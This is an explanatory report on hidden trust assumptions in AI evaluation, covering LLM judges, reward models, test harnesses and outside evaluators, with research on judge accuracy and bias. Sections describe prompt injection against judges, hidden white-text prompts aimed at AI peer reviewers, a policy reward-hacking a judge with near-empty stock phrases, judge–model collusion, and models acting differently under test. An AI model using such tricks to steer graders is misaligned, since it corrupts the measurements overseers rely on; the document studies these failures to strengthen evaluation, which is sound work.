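# Hidden trust assumptions in AI evaluation: automated graders, reward models and external evaluators

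## How an AI test result is produced and what it takes on trust

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI model a set of tasks, scores its responses, and reports the scores as evidence of what the model can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations today test large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Developers look at the results before releasing a model, and customers do so before buying one.

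An AI test result is usually reported as a single number. That number depends on the choice of tasks, several pieces of software, the people who ran the test and wrote it up, and often a second AI model that did the scoring. A fault in any of these can change the number without making it look odd.

The example used throughout is invented. A developer wants to know how often its new model helps with requests it should refuse. Staff put together 1,000 prompts that ask for help with crimes, such as breaking into a computer network, and collect one answer to each. A second language model reads the answers and marks 20 as harmful. The developer reports a harmful-answer rate of 2%, and an outside organisation confirms it. A hospital group looking for an AI assistant reads the figure and buys the model.

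### From tasks to a reported number

Testers first choose what to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises them to define this target precisely before they run anything (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). In the example, the target is how often the model complies with criminal requests, and the 1,000 prompts represent all such requests that users might send. Many testers use an existing benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. They then have to ask whether the model was trained on those tasks, in which case a good score may reflect memory.

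Testers next set the conditions for each task: the wording, any standing instructions, how much randomness the model's output may contain, how long it may reason, and whether its safeguards are on. These choices affect the score, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) illustrates with prompt layout. A model that learned from conversations in one format can fail badly on the same questions in another. Testers often try several versions of a prompt to find the one that works best. The Network wants them to do this on separate items from the ones they report, since otherwise they fit the prompt to the questions that determine the score.

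A program called the test harness loads the prompts, sends them to the model, collects the answers and passes them to the grader. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the benchmark the "what" of an evaluation and the harness the "how", and treat the soundness of each separately. Even a well-designed benchmark yields unreliable scores if the harness running it is fragile.

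The grader is whatever turns an output into a score. Someone then has to combine the scores, and can honestly do so in more than one way. If the developer had collected three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and 60 prompts had each produced exactly one harmful answer, it could have reported 2% (60 of 3,000 answers were harmful) or 6% (60 of 1,000 prompts produced a harmful answer).

A careful report gives the model version, the settings and a range of uncertainty. For 20 harmful answers in 1,000, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. That range accounts only for chance in which prompts were sampled, and it assumes that all 1,000 verdicts are correct.

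In the last step, someone relies on the report. In January 2026 the US standards agency NIST requested comments on draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of such reports. Regulators use them too. The Network points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show validity and reproducibility. The hospital group in the example has the 2% figure, the name of the organisation that confirmed it, and perhaps a few pages on method.

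### Programs, reward models, LLM judges and people

The simplest grader is a program. It may compare an answer with a stored correct one, or run the model's code against a set of tests. It applies its rule identically every time, but it works only when a rule can recognise a correct answer. For example, a program that looks for the word "Paris" will reject "the French capital".

A reward model is an AI model that learns from human preferences. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one, and the model learns from these choices to give any new output a numerical score. An LLM judge is a language model that reads an output and grading instructions, often a rubric that defines each score, and writes a verdict. It can assess a new question with new instructions and no retraining. The fourth kind of grader is a person. People make mistakes and disagree, but their careful verdicts usually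 supply the reference labels, which are the answers treated as correct when testing other kinds of grader.

Evaluators can freely combine these kinds of graders. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has offered its customers graders that match strings, measure text similarity, run custom code or use a model to assign a score.

Developers have moved from human graders to LLM judges mostly because human grading takes so long. If a person needs three minutes per answer, grading 1,000 answers takes 50 hours. Repeating the test on twenty checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its training, takes 1,000 hours. A judge model can grade many answers at once. Ordinary programs are faster still, but they handle free-form text poorly, and much of what language models produce is free-form text. The best automatic tool for deciding whether two differently worded answers mean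 the same thing is a language model, so the test relies on the same kind of system being tested.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, advises its customers that many questions with slightly weaker automatic grading are better than a few graded by hand. This is sound for random errors, which tend to cancel out as the number of questions grows, but not for an error that the judge repeats on every answer of a certain kind. The Network is more cautious, warning that automation can lead testers to favour whatever a machine scores easily. It tells them to compare automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

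A grader can also be used for either measurement or training. In measurement, its score describes a model without changing it. In reinforcement learning, a training method, the model being trained (the policy) produces outputs, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI built one grader tool for both purposes, with scores from 0 to 1, but is now retiring it. The effect of a flaw in the grader depends on the use. If a grader wrongly passes harmful answers that open politely, a measurement will miscount any such answers the model gives. Training with the same grader rewards those answers, so the next version of the model may produce more of them.

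### What counts as a trust assumption

The term "trust assumption" comes from security engineering. *Security Requirements Engineering* (Haley, Laney and colleagues, 2008) defines it as an explicit or implicit choice to trust some part of the world to behave as expected. Analysts cannot examine everything a system touches, so they assume that whatever they leave out will do no harm. The paper's example is the compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run. Most analysts leave it out of a security review, although Ken Thompson showed in his Turing Award lecture that a doctored compiler can plant a hidden entrance in the software it translates. *Arguing satisfaction of security requirements* (Moffett, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2006) separates properties an analyst can demonstrate, such as the type of encryption in use, from those the analyst can only argue for, such as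 people's willingness to keep a password secret.

For AI evaluation, it is more useful to define a trust assumption narrowly, as something that nobody checked but that must be true for a test result to mean what its publishers say it means. An unchecked assumption can still be true, just as most compilers contain no malicious code.

A known limitation differs from a trust assumption because the reader can see it. If the developer states that all 1,000 prompts are in English, the hospital group knows not to rely on the 2% figure for requests in Spanish. A measured error rate is more useful because the reader can adjust the figure with it. If specialists relabel a sample of the answers and find that the judge misses one harmful answer in four, the reader can revise the 2%, but must still trust that the sample resembles the rest.

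When a grader applies one fixed rule, it is easy to wrongly assume that it makes no errors because nobody has measured them. Such a grader gives the same answer the same verdict every time, so there is no disagreement between raters to measure, and its consistency can be mistaken for accuracy. Under the assessment procedure in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), testers cannot complete their estimate of a pipeline's overall validity until someone has compared the grader's verdicts with human ones.

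### The nine premises behind a test result

A score supports a conclusion only together with assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M(F)$ is the measurement on a set of models $F$, $A$ is the added assumptions and $I$ is the inference that someone wants to draw. From educational testing they adapt a routine for handling $A$: state the inference, list the conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against each condition, then cut the inference back to what the evidence supports.

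In the example, the measurement is that 20 of 1,000 verdicts were "harmful". The inference is that the model gave harmful help on about 2% of these prompts and that the hospital group can rely on the figure. This inference is modest because it leaves open whether the prompts resemble what hospital staff will type and whether a product built on the model will behave as the model did. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, examines the longer chains of reasoning that address such questions and observes that if a rubric mis-scores the answers it is applied to, the failure comes before any of those further steps.

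Even the modest inference needs nine premises.

1. *The grader's verdicts are accurate on these outputs.* Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 answers are really harmful. The judge catches 12 of them, misses 38, and wrongly flags 8 harmless answers. These 8 are false positives. The total is still 20, so the report still gives 2% where the truth is 5%, which lies well outside the published interval. The judge is right on 954 answers out of 1,000, and an accuracy of 95% sounds reassuring. A judge that marked every answer "safe" would score almost the same.

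2. *The graded text cannot steer the grader.* An LLM judge takes in the answer as part of its own prompt, so words in the answer can affect the verdict as well as be the object of it. An answer might begin with a paragraph about responsible use and then give working instructions for the break-in. If the opening tips the judge towards "safe", the log contains one more ordinary verdict of "safe".

3. *The score keeps its meaning when models are trained on it.* The developer is unhappy with 2% and uses the same judge to train the next version, whose rate comes out at 0.2%. Perhaps the new model refuses more. Or perhaps it has drifted towards harmful answers of the sort that this judge overlooks. Both would bring the number down, and the number alone cannot separate them.

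4. *The test machinery measures the task.* The connection to the model drops on 200 prompts, and the harness records an empty answer for each. The judge finds nothing harmful in an empty answer and passes all 200. The real rate among the answers that arrived is 20 in 800, or 2.5%. Zhao and colleagues explain why such faults escape notice: an evaluation produces an average, and a fault in the software can appear as a small shift in the average instead of a crash.

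5. *The grader's errors are independent of the graded model.* Say again that 50 answers are harmful, and that the judge overlooks one harmful answer in ten. If its oversights fall at random, about 5 get through. But the judge may come from the same model family as the model it grades, with much the same training data behind both. The kinds of request that the model fails to treat as dangerous may then be the ones that the judge fails to recognise too, and far more than 5 of the 50 could pass. Adding a second judge from the same family would produce agreement, which a reader could easily mistake for confirmation.

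6. *The grader does not favour one outcome.* Here the judge has no blind spot. It can tell that an answer is harmful and passes it all the same, because the false verdict benefits the model under test. The name for this is collusion, and it need not involve any exchange between the two models. In the log, a verdict of this kind looks exactly like an honest mistake.

7. *Whoever ran the test chose and reported fairly.* The developer runs the 1,000 prompts under four different sets of standing instructions and gets 2%, 4%, 5% and 7%. It publishes the 2%, with an accurate account of the settings that produced it. Every sentence in the report is true, and the hospital group has no means of knowing that three other runs exist.

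8. *Outsiders could see enough to check.* The organisation that confirmed the result had a week, the public version of the model and the developer's own judge. It sent the same 1,000 prompts and got 2% again, along with the same 38 missed answers. Repeating a test with the same grader shows that the number is stable, and a wrong number can be stable. More time and the judge's logs might have exposed the misses, though not necessarily everything else, since models can behave differently when they notice a test.

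9. *Outsiders were free to say what they found.* Suppose instead that the organisation did relabel the answers by hand and arrived at 5%. Its contract lets the developer approve anything it publishes, and the sentence about 5% does not survive the review. The hospital group reads that an independent body examined the model, which is true.

Reynolds quotes the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who says that evidence for one of these premises does not make up for a lack of evidence for another. Even a flawless judge is no use if the harness passes it empty answers. Reynolds adds that two well-supported steps may not connect. For example, the developer might have an excellent study of its judge's accuracy on answers from last year's model. Before applying that study to the new model, someone still has to show that the new model's answers are similar enough to last year's.

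How much each premise matters depends on the design of the test. When a program marks a multiple-choice exam by exact match, the graded text has almost no way to influence the grader, but the result still depends as much as any other on working software and fair reporting. A test that a company runs for its own engineers does not rely on outsiders. A safety score depends on all nine premises if an LLM judge produces it, the developer also trains against that judge, and an outside body vouches for the score.

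## Whether automated judges are accurate on the outputs they grade

In the invented example, the judge missed 38 of the 50 harmful answers, and its log looked normal. To find errors like these, someone has to compare the judge's verdicts with reference labels for the same outputs. Researchers have done this for many judges and found that some are right about 96% of the time, while others do little better than guessing.

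### Accuracy, consistency and agreement

A judge is accurate to the extent that its verdicts match the reference labels. A single accuracy figure can mislead when harm is rare, so testers use both sensitivity, the share of harmful answers the judge flags, and specificity, the share of harmless answers it clears.

Consistency means giving the same verdict when grading the same output again. It is easy to measure because it needs no reference labels, but a judge that always picks the first of two answers is perfectly consistent, whether or not that answer is better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) covers 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgements. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly but also had the strongest bias towards one position.

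Agreement with other judges is also weak evidence that a judge is accurate, since judges can make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Mila, a Canadian institute, found several kinds of request on which four safety judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong.

Even agreement with people needs a correction for luck. If two graders each say "safe" at random 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of answers. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

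$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which luck alone would make them agree. The two random graders get a kappa of 0. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85% raw agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance probably explains only part of that drop, because 85% agreement on two equally common verdicts would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and the kappa may include them.

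Each of these figures describes a judge on one set of outputs. Suppose a judge clears every flat refusal but only half of the harmless answers that discuss a crime in general terms. If 90% of a model's harmless answers are flat refusals, the judge's specificity is 95%. If only 20% of the next model's harmless answers are flat refusals, the same judge's specificity is 60%. Rankings of judges also depend on the outputs they grade. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct.

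### How judge errors change a reported rate

If $p$ is the true rate of harmful answers, $s$ the judge's sensitivity and $c$ its specificity, then on average

$$\text{reported} = s \times p + (1 - c) \times (1 - p).$$

The first term counts harmful answers that the judge catches, and the second counts harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The relation is much older than language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits Rogan and Gladen (1978) with the classic method for working backwards from the reported rate to the true one.

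If 5% of answers are harmful, a judge that catches 95% of harmful answers and clears 90% of harmless ones would flag 14.25% of all answers, nearly three times the true rate. Out of 2,000 answers, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 190 of the 1,900 harmless ones, so two thirds of the 285 flagged answers would be false positives. False positives outnumber correct flags, despite the judge's low error rates, because there are nineteen times as many harmless answers as harmful ones.

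*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The error changes direction at a true rate of $(1-c)/[(1-c)+(1-s)]$, which is two thirds for the judge above. The judge in the invented example caught only 24% of harmful answers and rarely flagged a harmless one. Its error changes direction at about 1%, and the true rate was higher than that, so the judge understated it.

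These errors partly cancel out in a comparison of two models if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. The reported gap is then the true gap multiplied by $s + c - 1$, or 0.85 here, and the better model still comes out ahead. But the judge's error rates often depend on which model's answers it is grading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that both give harmful answers exactly half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports a harmful-answer rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if it catches 76% of harmful answers and clears 84% of harmless ones from the first system, against 90% and 70% for the second.

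Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often marked as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct every model's score can put the wrong model ahead.

### Safety judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* examines judges that researchers use to measure jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The team gave 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, to four open-weight models, which anyone can download: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B.

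The study used five attack methods. Direct prompting sends the request unchanged. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request. GCG adds text found by automated search, and GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's scores to guide that search. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of each request.

People labelled 6,642 of the resulting outputs from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted scores of 3 and above as harmful. The labellers rated whether the model was complying, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as compliance. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid other people to label the remaining 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the paid assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

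The team then compared the verdicts of four judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) with these labels. They used a subset of 2,746 outputs in which half the outputs for each combination of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would score 50%. Many results were close to that. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% on outputs from Llama and up to 58% on outputs from the larger Gemma. Making a judge stricter or more lenient did not help. JailJudge's scores barely separated Llama's harmful outputs from its harmless ones. On a measure of this separation where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, JailJudge got between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

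The researchers blame three kinds of shift between the outputs developers use to validate judges and the outputs judges grade in these tests. Attacks can produce garbled or unusual text (attack shift), each model has its own writing style (model shift), and some subjects are harder to judge than others (data shift). For example, subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence. The effects combine unpredictably, so an attack whose outputs are hard to judge on one model can be easier to judge on another.

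"Coin flip" is a fair description of these results, but not of safety judges in general, because of how the team chose the outputs. Another judge, StrongREJECT, first scored all the outputs, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. This saved a lot of labelling, since most attacks end in a refusal. But people never saw the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed, so the study cannot show how much harm judges overlook in total. The sample is also harder to judge than ordinary output, because StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless answer in it and had filtered out most of the plain refusals that judges classify easily.

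The labels are open to some dispute. A judge that uses a narrower definition of harm might not flag an answer that these labellers marked as partial compliance, and the study would count that as an error.

The paper also contains two errors. It once gives the total as 6,442, although the two batches of labels add up to 6,642. It also describes the 1,437 harmful outputs as 78% of the sample and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts give 21.6% and 78.4%, so the percentages appear to be swapped. That would mean people found nearly four in five of the outputs flagged by StrongREJECT to be harmless, rather than about one in five.

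Suppose that Best-of-N makes 10,000 attempts and 10 of them produce harmful outputs. A judge that catches all 10 and clears 99% of the rest will still flag about 100 harmless outputs. Researchers commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags even one attempt, so with enough attempts, an attack can score well on false positives alone.

To correct for this, the team multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that people also found harmful. The paper plots the corrected rates but doesn't give the numbers. In its leading example, Best-of-N drops from the most successful attack to the least. The corrected rates could be too low, because the correction removes false positives but doesn't add back harmful outputs the judge missed.

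The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request before calling an attack successful. If each flagged output had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, there would be a 70% chance that at least one of five was harmful. They also released ReliableBench, a set of the 41 requests that judges grade best, on which average accuracy rises to 70%. A test limited to those requests is easier to trust, but it doesn't cover the kinds of harm that are difficult for judges to grade.

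### Order, length and tone

Judges also react to things unrelated to an answer's quality, such as whether it comes first or second in a comparison. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, then swapped the order of the summaries. When the judges had to name a winner, the swap changed it in 24% of pairs for the most stable judge, GPT-OSS-120b, and in 53% for the least stable, DeepSeek-V3.1. Detecting this problem requires no human labels, because a judge that picks a different summary after the swap must be wrong in one of the two orders.

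The favoured position was usually the one next to the article, so moving the article could reverse the bias. Prompt layout may also explain why other studies found opposite biases in GPT-4o-mini. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), it mostly favoured the second of two summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much stronger bias in the same direction, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no bias on the same material.

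The summaries in the *Guardian* study were nearly paraphrases of each other, and Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when two texts differ little. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found much smaller position effects for some judges. The first position's share of wins differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. This measure can miss some position bias, because a judge that wrongly favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in equally many others would score zero.

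The evidence on length conflicts more sharply. In the *Guardian* study, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. When the researchers held every summary to about 10% of its article's length, the longer one won 57%, and the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict fell from about 0.25 to about 0.16. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges they tested, and concluded that length bias has mostly gone away. But both studies used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b as judges, so better judges cannot fully explain the difference, which must come at least partly from the tasks or the way each team set up its test.

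Favouring a longer answer is a mistake only if the extra words add nothing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two cases by having judges choose between an answer and a padded version of it, and between a complete answer and a shortened one. Three judges favoured the padded versions, while a Claude judge slightly favoured the originals. All four chose the complete answer over the shortened one at least 88% of the time.

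The tone of an output can change an automated judge's verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. In *Know Thy Judge*, also from 2025, changing the style of the outputs raised a safety judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. A model that habitually apologises could therefore look safer than a blunt one that otherwise behaves the same way, even if nobody is trying to fool the judge.

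### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

Evaluators can check their own judges for some of these problems. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from the research organisation RAND that edits outputs and checks how a judge responds. Its verdict should change when an edit reverses the correct verdict, for example by turning a harmful answer into a refusal, but not when an edit alters only the spacing, wording or length. The software also gives the judge identical text several times.

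The RAND team tested four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. On HarmBench, the judges gave the expected verdict 72% of the time after a paraphrase, but only 50% to 62% of the time after changes to blank lines, spaces or indentation. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about threats to national security and public safety, they gave the expected verdict more often after spacing changes (73% to 83%) than after paraphrases (58%). When they graded student essays from 1 to 6, they gave the expected score to resubmitted essays only 38% of the time, though the standard was strict and counted a score one point off as a failure.

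The team also tested judges on records of AI agents carrying out tasks over many steps, using Claude Opus 4.5 in place of Sonnet. Opus missed 31% of the violations the researchers had planted, and Gemini flagged 25% of the records that should have passed. Llama, the cheapest of the four judges, matched or beat the others on most of the benchmarks.

These experiments used only ten items from each of three benchmarks and sixteen from the fourth, so a single item can move a score by several points. The expected verdicts also depend partly on language models. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the edits and Gemini 3 Pro checked them, although people reviewed the results and corrected many of the agent records.

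### Where judges do well, and how noisy people are

LLM judges became popular largely because Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 had high agreement with people on the general quality of chatbot answers. The best judges have improved since then and are now rarely wrong on questions with an objectively correct answer. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the reference labels 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 matched them 95.6% of the time, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.88.

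On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, none of the 21 judges had a kappa above 0.51. Some of that shortfall is probably due to disagreement among people, since no judge can reliably match two careful readers who would choose different answers.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) shows how much noise in human ratings can matter when they are used to check LLM judges. In the study, 151 people and three LLM judges rated models' answers for traits such as caution and wordiness. The correlation between the human and LLM ratings of each model averaged 0.51 across the traits. People agreed only modestly with each other about individual answers, scoring between 0.18 and 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

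The LLM judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual number of words, against 0.44 for people. Much of this difference may be due to noise in the human ratings, rather than to people noticing something subtler than length. The human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits their correlation with anything else to about $\sqrt{0.31} \approx 0.56$, and 0.44 is about four-fifths of that limit.

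Evaluators can also use a limited number of human labels to measure a judge's errors, then correct its verdicts on a much larger set of outputs. Lee and colleagues worked out when this gives a more precise estimate than using the same labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough for this on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. None of the seven judges they tried was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models.

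Specialist subjects are harder for automated judges. Zarei and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Szymanski and colleagues in which LLM judges agreed with experts only about two thirds of the time on tasks that needed expert knowledge.

Safety tests are demanding in a different way, because the harm they are meant to detect is often rare. Suppose 2% of answers are harmful, the judge flags 95% of those, and the developer wants at most one in ten flagged answers to be a false positive. The judge must then clear about 99.8% of harmless answers. Human labels that are wrong even 1% of the time are too noisy to confirm that the judge meets this standard.

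## Whether the graded text can steer the grader

An LLM judge reads the answer in the same stream of text as its instructions, so something written in a bad answer may lead the judge to pass it, even if the judge is accurate on ordinary answers. Developers can put markers around the answer, but the markers are also text, and nothing forces the model to treat the words between them only as material to grade.

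As Li, Wu and Liu explain in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), the verdict of a yes-or-no judge comes down to the sign of

$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}},$$

where $z_{\text{No}}$ and $z_{\text{Yes}}$ are the scores the model gives to "No" and "Yes" as the next word after the prompt. The verdict is "No" if $F$ is positive and "Yes" if it is negative. The wording of an answer can push $F$ below zero without making the answer any better.

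An answer sometimes contains an instruction addressed to the judge, which security researchers call prompt injection. Judges also sometimes approve answers that contain almost nothing. As the previous section described, real but irrelevant features of an answer, such as its length and tone, can sway the verdict too.

### Near-empty answers that judges approve

Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run went wrong, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They were training a model on reasoning questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge compared each response with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it approved and 0 if it didn't. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). Many were stock phrases that introduce a solution without giving one, and the judge kept approving them.

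The team then tested a range of judges on ten responses with no content. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were stock openings, three of them in languages other than English. None of the ten answers any question, so every approval is a false positive. The table shows each judge's average approval rate across the ten.

| Judge | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | High-school maths (MATH) | Competition maths (AIME) | Multi-subject questions | General reasoning | Overall |
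|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 66.2% | 76.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 51.4% | 62.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 20.2% | 14.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 12.4% |
| General-Verifier | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
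| Master-RM 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

A judge that looks safe on one set of questions may not be safe on another. Claude 4 Sonnet did worst on competition maths, where o1 did best. The averages also hide extreme cases such as General-Verifier, a model built specifically to check answers. On competition maths, it rejected most of the ten responses almost every time but approved one stock phrase on 87% of the questions.

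An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed any of this. On 500 normal responses, Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders (kappa 0.88). The flaw can also matter when nobody is cheating. In the invented example, a dropped connection left 200 answers blank. Claude 4 Sonnet approved a blank space on 58% of the MATH questions, and at that rate it would mark about 115 of 200 blank maths answers correct.

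The cause is still uncertain. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, says that judges tend to solve the question themselves instead of assessing the response. That would fit an experiment in which Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B's false positive rate fell from 88% to zero on school arithmetic and from 79% to 3% on high-school maths. It fell only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning, where judges often need to see the question.

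Two other remedies were unreliable. Using a larger model did not consistently lower the false positive rate, which was higher for the Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters than for those with 7 and 14 billion. Having the judge reason step by step and take a majority vote over five attempts lowered the 72-billion model's overall false positive rate from 67% to 51%, but raised the 7-billion model's from 13% to 40%.

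The team responded by retraining the judge. They started with 160,000 graded responses from earlier work and added 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, each labelled as wrong. They trained two judges on this set and called them Master-RMs. The smaller one approved the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time and the larger one 0.8%, with worst cases of 2.9% and 5.4%. The smaller judge's kappa with human graders was 0.90, so it had not learned to reject everything.

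Most of the improvement seems to come from training the model as a judge at all. The smaller Master-RM was trained from Qwen2.5-7B, which had a false positive rate of 12.6%. Another judge, trained from the same model on only the original 160,000 examples, had a rate of 1.1%.

### Instructions and other deliberate attacks

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well judges withstand people who try to raise the score of their own submission. Its test suite, RobustJudge, covers 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 judges. The researchers had a weak model write poor answers, checked by hand that they were poor, and then altered them to try to win a better verdict.

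When judges scored translations one at a time, the strongest attack, which combines several kinds of injected text, succeeded 95% of the time across four judges. Any rise in the score, however small, counted as a success if a change in the answer's quality didn't explain it. When judges instead chose between the altered answer and a good reference answer, they failed to pick the reference 51% of the time. This second figure is hard to interpret because judges saw each pair in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first answer would fail 50% of the time without any attack.

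Seven attacks raised GPT-5's scores in 83% of cases, but the average shift was equivalent to only about 1.2 points out of 10. That could change a close ranking but would rarely turn a terrible answer into an excellent one. The attacks succeeded in 92% of cases against the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with an average shift of about 2.6 points. One attack, which tells the judge to disregard its context, moved that model's scores by about 8.6 points. The attacks succeeded in 71% of cases against GPT-4o, so the newer GPT-5 was not harder to influence. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the strongest judges now in use may behave differently.

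Judges were easier to manipulate on subjective tasks. In the comparisons with a reference answer, they failed about 70% of the time on text summaries and about 30% of the time on maths, logic and factual knowledge.

The wording of the judge's prompt also had a large effect. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an earlier version of RobustJudge, which tested 12 judges and found that changing the prompt template shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points. In the current version, one attack succeeded against Mistral-7B 37.5% of the time with a plain prompt and 96% of the time with the prompt from Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. The same attack never succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B with the Arena-Hard prompt, but it succeeded 73% of the time when that judge used a template from Google. None of the three templates in common use was consistently the safest. The RobustJudge researchers wrote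 a better one by testing changes to each part of the prompt in turn, which cut the attack's success rate against Mistral to 14%.

Success rates in the wider literature vary with the attacker's effort. In one study in the survey, handwritten injections worked at most about 40% of the time, while automatically optimised ones worked 89% to 99% of the time on four open-weight judges. Attackers may not need access to the judge they want to fool. Text optimised against a small Llama model also worked 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% of the time on GPT-4, both of which are old models. In another study, attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus succeeded 27% to 44% of the time, and using a committee of seven different models reduced this to between 10% and 19%.

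### Hidden instructions in academic papers

The best-documented cases outside the laboratory come from academic peer review, where some reviewers paste papers into a chatbot. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden prompts in papers from 14 institutions in eight countries. The Japan Times put the number of papers at 17 and said authors had hidden the prompts in white text or tiny fonts, which people overlook but software can read. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counts 18 papers, with prompts ranging from a simple demand for praise to a detailed framework for the review.

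Some people defended the prompts as traps for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* rejects this defence because the prompts consistently served their authors' interests. A trap could have asked for a phrase that would reveal AI use instead of asking for a good review.

It is unclear how well these particular prompts worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test in which researchers added one of the prompts to two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o for reviews. The reviews mentioned weaknesses even though the prompt said not to. They were positive, but so were the reviews written without the prompt. Later experiments found clearer effects. In *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro partly resisted hidden instructions, but its scores still drifted upwards, as did those of Claude Haiku 4.5.

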